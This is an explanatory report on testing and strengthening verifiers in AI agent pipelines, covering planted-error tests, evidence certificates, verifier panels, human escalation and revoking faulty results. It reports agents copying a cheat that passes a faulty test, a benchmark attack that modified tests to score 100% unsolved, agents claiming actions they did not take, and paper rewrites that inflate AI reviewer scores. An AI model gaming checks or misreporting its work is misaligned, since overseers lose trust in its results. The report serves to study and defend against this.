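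When Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the verdict, they copied it far more often if it was marked as accepted. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most still cheated. Approval also made the error harder to correct. After a teammate warned about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the copied code was marked as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

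A better verifier would not have entirely stopped the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a model reviewed the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat, because the code still showed them a method that worked. False rejections also led some agents to cheat. When agents saw six teammates fail with honest code, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that started with an empty record.

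Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

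Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. The wrong-year figure is an honest mistake and would spread more simply, as other agents looked up the approved number and built on it.

Wrong rejections can spread through an agent's memory too. Many systems save a verifier's criticisms so that later attempts can learn from them. This works when something outside the verifier, such as a program that runs or crashes, shows whether an attempt succeeded. An open mathematical problem has no such outside check, and *Viva La Vida* reports that its system's verifier contaminated the memory without any attacker. In the revenue pipeline, a saved note that "15% contradicts the annual report" could steer every later attempt away from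 the right answer.

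## How can a verifier be tested and strengthened, and its mistakes undone?

To measure a verifier's error rates, a team has to run it on drafts already known to be correct or wrong, because the gate's log records each verdict but not whether the verdict was right. Correct drafts give an estimate of a, the verifier's acceptance rate for correct work, and wrong drafts give an estimate of b, its false acceptance rate.

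### Planted errors and labelled samples

A team can get such drafts by asking a person to judge a sample of the pipeline's real output, or by planting errors in correct results. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did both in *DOCOPS*, a set of 210 tasks in which agents edit spreadsheets, text documents, slides and PDFs. Each task has its own checking program, which reads the internal structure of the finished file. For example, the program can distinguish a working formula from a number typed in its place, or confirm that the agent left the other worksheets unchanged.

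For the labelled sample, a doctoral student inspected the files behind 128 verdicts and agreed with 122 (95%). The programs had passed three bad files and failed three good ones. To plant errors, Jiang, Cao and colleagues made 180 controlled changes to 36 outputs that had passed. The changes ranged from wrong content to missing and corrupted files, and the programs detected 174 of them.

The 95% agreement alone does not determine a or b. The value of b is the three false passes divided by the number of bad files in the sample, which would be about 5% if 64 files were bad and 15% if 20 were. The planted errors give a direct figure of 6 misses in 180, or 3.3%, but this may be too low because a missing file is easier to notice than most mistakes agents make. The 180 changes were also made to just 36 files, so they are not 180 independent tests.

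A test with planted errors also needs unaltered drafts, since a verifier that rejects everything would catch every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of models that review scientific papers, used 45 papers with planted errors and 15 clean ones in each of two fields. The errors must also be possible to find, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that such studies rarely establish this. If a team changed 400 million to 368 million in the revenue draft and gave the verifier no annual report, the team would learn little about the verifier's judgement from a miss.

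A test of a verifier should score its verdict and ignore its comments. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered numbers in scientific papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text, then had models review the papers. The reviewers quoted the wrong numbers, but a single wrong number hardly lowered a paper's score. A gate that released every paper above a minimum score would let the error through even though the review noted it. A controller could avoid this by rejecting any paper with a confirmed contradiction, whatever its score.

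Even expert labels can be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks chosen from those that passed the screening, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues test a benchmark's official verifier before they use its verdicts as labels. The verifier must accept the reference solution and give the same verdicts on three runs. They also delete its checks one at a time to see whether the verdict on any test case changes. If no verdict changes, the test cases cannot show whether the deleted check works.

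### Ten out of ten

*The Brain That Goes Quiet* (Jo, 2026) describes a system in which a large model prepares answers from a set of documents in advance and a small model delivers them on a laptop. A gate compares each answer with its source before it is stored. Jo tested the gate on 16 labelled cases. It blocked all ten with planted errors, such as invented facts, wrong numbers and reversed logic, and admitted all six that the sources supported.

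If a gate blocks all ten wrong answers in a test, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a gate that accepts up to about a quarter of wrong answers. A gate that accepts a share b of wrong answers, independently each time, blocks ten in a row with probability (1 − b)^10, which is 5% when b is about 0.26. By the same calculation, six correct admissions out of six are compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 39%.

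If a gate accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and 26% of wrong ones (b = 0.26), and the author is right 60% of the time, only 84% of the released answers are correct. Jo is rightly cautious, concluding that "the gate is operational at its configured threshold" and expecting subtler errors to get past it more often.

If a verifier rejects all n wrong drafts in a test, the upper limit on b at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, which is 3% for 100 drafts and 1% for 300. The verifier that needed b below 1.4% for 99% of its released answers to be correct would have to reject more than 210 wrong drafts in a row to show that it met that requirement. Those drafts should come from the author whose work the verifier will check in use, because b also depends on the author.

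### Certificates that carry evidence

Many verifiers return only a score, so a developer has little to inspect when the score is wrong. When *Agent-as-a-Verifier* ran one such verifier on 180 attempts at software tasks, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The choice between two attempts often depended on a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* instead uses a certificate that lists the claims in a piece of work, the checks each one requires, the resulting evidence and the verdict. One model splits the agent's work into claims. A second model writes the conditions for success from the task and a description of the starting files. The second model is not given the agent's account of its work or the result, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".

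A critic then looks for cases where every check on the list passes but the claim is false, and cases where the claim is true but a check fails. In the revenue pipeline, the checks might be that both figures appear in the annual report and that the division is right. The critic could object that both checks can pass when a figure is from the wrong year, and the system would add a check of the column heading.

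Other models propose how to run each check, then run it and review the outcome. Ordinary code combines the outcomes, and no model can award a pass. If only the log of the agent's actions supports a final result, and nothing in the finished files does, the certificate marks the result as unverified.

The first experiment used 445 recorded attempts, five at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Only the 36 tasks with both correct and incorrect attempts could show whether one verifier was better than another. Ranking by certificates put a correct attempt first on 30 of them, compared with 24 for a score-based verifier running the same model. The scoring may have favoured the certificates, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct, whereas a real pipeline has to choose one attempt to release. Certificates probably tie more often than fine-grained scores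 because they have only a few possible verdicts.

In the second experiment, the verifier returned failed checks to an agent that was still working. The table compares this agent with the same agent working alone.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier | Solved only with the verifier | Solved only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
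| Terminal-Bench (software) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (security flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

None of the three differences is conclusive alone, but across all three, 30 tasks favoured the verifier and nine went against it, a split that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001 on an exact sign test). In one mathematics problem, the agent working alone gave a wrong value, off by about 10^−15, an error that no numerical comparison would have exposed. The agent with the verifier gave the same value at first, but the verifier refuted it by analysis and the agent corrected it.

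The verifier made the work take about ten times as long. The agent working alone did not get the same extra computation, so some of the gain may come from that computation rather than from the certificates.

In the first experiment, using the certificates to choose between attempts led to a bad choice on six tasks. On two of them, the verifier certified wrong work because it had used the agent's own finished files as the standard of correctness, which is a risk for any gate. On two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally, and on the last two it could not run the decisive checks. Using a stronger model in every role corrected some wrong verdicts, but both the original and the stronger model approved a repaired database after checking it against the agent's own repair. The revenue pipeline would make the same mistake if the verifier confirmed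 the 2024 figure by looking it up in the research agent's notes.

### Verifiers written before the work exists

A verifier that sees the result before deciding what to check may choose checks that suit the result. Zhang, Bai and colleagues have a coding agent write a separate verifier for each task before anyone attempts it. The agent sees the task and the starting files, but not a reference solution.

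Without help, coding agents write checks that need evidence the verifier will not have, so Veritas first gives them a list of the evidence that will be available. If nothing on the list can settle a requirement, the coding agent has to declare it unchecked. When a conversation and a database both bear on a requirement, the database takes precedence, because the agent being checked can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

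Agents also overlook duties that come from company policy, such as asking for confirmation before a refund, so Veritas provides a searchable library of 19,603 rules. There are no attempts to test the verifier on, so Veritas mostly relies on nine short principles instead. One is to make every check as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong. It is still possible to run the new verifier on the untouched starting files. If it accepts them even though nobody has worked on the task, the agent has to rewrite the verifier.

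Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. A perfect verifier has a κ of 1. If 90% of drafts are correct, a verifier that accepts everything matches 90% of the labels but has a κ of 0. Veritas is the existing coding agent OpenCode with the three additions, so comparing the two shows what the additions contributed. All the agents in the table ran the same model.

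| Benchmark | OpenCode alone | Veritas | Best of seven unaided agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The rule library is active only when the verifier can read the agent's messages, which it can do only in the customer service benchmark. The gains on the other three benchmarks must therefore come from the evidence list and the principles. The last two rows are the fairer test, because Zhang, Bai and colleagues had used the first two benchmarks while designing the additions. A verifier with a κ of 0.47 or 0.55 is still far from reliable enough to have sole authority over final results.

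The additions also helped other agents, raising Claude Code's κ on Terminal-Bench from 0.24 to 0.59, higher than Veritas's own score. Unaided agents did poorly there partly because they often failed to deliver a working verifier, and a missing verdict counted as an error. The verifiers they did deliver erred mostly by rejecting correct work, as in *VerifierBench*.

### Tuning a rubric

When a result needs a model to score it against a rubric, the criteria should not overlap. Rosset and colleagues found that when criteria depend on one another, an agent can lose points several times for a single early mistake. For example, if an agent puts the wrong laptop in the basket, a rubric with separate criteria for the laptop's model, its price and the contents of the basket might penalise the agent three times.

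Other criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has run out, the rubric has a conditional criterion for each, and only the one that applies counts. Rosset and colleagues also have the verifier rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examine the few most relevant to each. Some earlier verifiers read all the screenshots at once or only the last few, and could miss something that appeared briefly in the middle of a long task.

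This design came out of 32 experiments over three weeks, with each version scored by its κ against human labels. Agreement rose from near zero to about 0.7. An AI research agent starting from scratch reached about 0.55 in roughly a day, mostly through small, cautious edits. When it started from the human design, it exceeded the best human result.

Repeated tuning makes a labelled sample unsuitable for the final measurement, because the version that wins after 32 comparisons may partly fit the quirks of those labels. The final measurement needs drafts that the designers have not used. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tuned Veritas over 32 rounds and kept a change only if it improved agreement on tasks set aside for validation, which left four changes.

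### The Claude Code team's practice

Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Claude Code, so the team that builds it depends heavily on automatic checks. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests above all. These tests operate the running program as a user would, for example by adding an item to a basket and continuing to the confirmation page. A feature can fail an end-to-end test even when its separate parts pass their own tests.

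Property tests start from a statement that should always hold, such as "an account balance can never become negative", and generate thousands of inputs to try to break it. Differential tests run an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In both cases, the expected result does not come from the agent that wrote the code, which keeps agents from copying a faulty formula into their own tests.

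*Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a program for a matrix calculation that had passed Terminal-Bench's official tests, which checked its answer on one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 generated inputs and found one on which the answer was wrong. The revenue draft would fail a simple version of a property test. Dividing 460 million by the claimed growth factor of 1.25 should give the figure under the report's "2024" heading, but it gives 368 million and the report has 400 million.

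Osmani also reports that a separate grader with a rubric raised success by up to 10 percentage points in Anthropic's internal tests of file generation.

These tests are worth little if the agent can change them. Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop* tells developers to save a failing test before the repair begins and to block edits to test files while the agent works. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an attack that scored 100% on three major benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify.

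The developer paddo examined the same team's code review in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and only findings that pass the vote reach the change's author. Failed tests and open security findings block the change. From June to September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

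But every AI reviewer in this process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them, more than half. These are one developer's records, and another review by Claude might also have caught some of the bugs.

### Panels of verifiers

The obvious response to numbers like these is to add verifiers. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, and they err independently. If the gate requires all three to accept, the acceptance rate for correct drafts, a, falls to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and the rate for wrong drafts, b, falls to 0.3³ = 0.027. The table compares voting rules for an author who is right 60% of the time.

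| Rule | Correct drafts accepted (a) | Wrong drafts accepted (b) | Share of released answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| Two of three accept | 97% | 22% | 87% |
| All three accept | 73% | 2.7% | 98% |

The majority rule loses fewer correct answers than a single verifier does, but most of the protection comes from unanimity.

These figures get much worse when verifiers share mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the wrong drafts contain a trap that fools every verifier, such as a misleading column layout, and each verifier independently accepts an eighth of the rest. Each still accepts 30% of wrong drafts, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. But the unanimous panel now accepts 20% of wrong drafts instead of 2.7%, and only 84% of released answers are correct. Adding verifiers cannot bring b below 20%, and each one added may refuse more correct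 drafts.

Recent measurements suggest that models share many mistakes. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences with reviews by up to eight models from different families. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

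In another part of the study, nine models acted as adjudicators, deciding whether to accept each submission. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a paper that the conference had rejected but all nine models accepted after reading AI-written reviews. A majority rejected it when they read the human reviews instead. Across the experiments, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

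Some of that gap is expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. A conference decision also doesn't prove a paper's quality. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The two findings are compatible, because one excellent reviewer can be useful even if seven similar ones add little.

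The case of the nine adjudicators suggests that verifiers can pick up an error from what they read. Wei, Mueller and colleagues found that rebuttal and discussion brought reviewers closer to agreement, but their shared errors persisted. The researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

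When verifiers share a weakness, an author also needs to exploit only one weakness instead of eight. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers agreed with each other excessively, and that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores they gave it.

Giving verifiers different evidence probably works better than varying the models alone. For the revenue question, one verifier could open the annual report, another could add up the quarterly results, and a program could recompute the rate. None of them would see the others' verdicts. A confusing column in the annual report would then mislead only one of the three. All three would still fail if the company had misstated its revenue everywhere.

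### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Even a well-built verifier will be unable to judge some drafts. The pipeline can then abstain, or escalate by asking a person for the verdict. The certificates in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* make an abstention more useful by recording which check could not run, so a person who receives the draft knows where to start.

Choosing which drafts to escalate is difficult. If every rejected draft were escalated, with p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a person would read 42 of every hundred drafts to recover six correct ones. Escalation works best when the system is less certain about its wrong answers than its right ones. Jo's system shows this pattern at a different step, when it matches a question to a stored answer. The best candidate typically led the runner-up by a clear margin in correct matches and by close to zero in wrong ones. Escalating the 12.3% of questions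 with the smallest margins could raise accuracy from 92.8% to 98.0%.

A panel offers a similar signal, because the controller can release unanimous acceptances, refuse unanimous rejections and escalate split votes. With the three independent verifiers above, a person would review about 41 of every hundred drafts, and only one wrong answer would go out unreviewed. With the shared trap, about eight wrong answers would go out unreviewed, because the verifiers agree on those drafts and so the rule doesn't escalate them. The rule would also have released, without human review, the paper that all nine adjudicators accepted.

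*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used a panel of three models to decide whether each review had found a planted error. The panel was unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and split or low-confidence verdicts went to a judge that had the full paper. The judge reversed only 2.7% of all decisions, but it was one of the three panel models, so it was poorly suited to catching mistakes that all three shared.

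To catch shared errors, someone has to check a random sample of accepted results as well as the doubtful ones. The sample also shows how the gate performs in real use. If 59 randomly chosen accepted results are all correct, fewer than about 5% of accepted results are wrong, at 95% confidence.

### Withdrawing a result and everything built on it

Suppose that a week after the 25% growth rate is released to the final store, a random check finds that it should be 15%. By then, a planning agent has used the rate to forecast revenue of 575 million dollars for fiscal 2026, instead of 529 million, and another agent has based a hiring plan on that forecast. Correcting only the growth rate would leave the forecast and the hiring plan unchanged.

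Danus can do better because it stores links from each fact to the earlier facts it depends on. When a fact turns out to be wrong, the system follows these links to remove it and every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The largest run had 8,616 links between facts, in chains up to 54 steps deep, which nobody could trace by hand. Liu and colleagues report that revocations were very rare and usually came from an error in a cited publication.

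Rerunning the verifier on the same proofs would not expose such an error, because it assumes published references are correct. The correction usually comes from a final review or a human expert. Catching errors early keeps such removals small, which is another reason to favour the early checks that remained in Vestrum.

Removing every dependent result can be too severe, because some may be right for other reasons. The hiring plan, for example, might also be sound at 15% growth. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* takes a milder approach. When an agent revises a claim, the system marks everything that depends on it as stale. It also judges the final result against the original task, so a broken step removes one reason to accept the result but doesn't automatically lead to its rejection.

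A store can also detect some outdated results before anyone complains. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), by the programmer nikomatsakis, describes one way to do this. When an agent makes a judgement that no program can check, it saves an evidence file with its inputs and reasons. A program then checks that the file exists and that the inputs are still accurate. If the company restated its 2024 revenue, the check would fail and an agent would have to judge the growth rate again. nikomatsakis also has other agents reread the old reasoning when nothing has changed, since a newer model may find something the first one missed.

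The controller can trace a withdrawn result only through recorded links. If the planning agent copied "25%" into its notes without citing the stored result, the controller cannot find the copy, nor can it find an email that a user has already sent. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that learned an acceptance had been reversed still copied the cheat. The controller should therefore remove a withdrawn result from the agents' working memory as well as from the store, and tell the people who received it.
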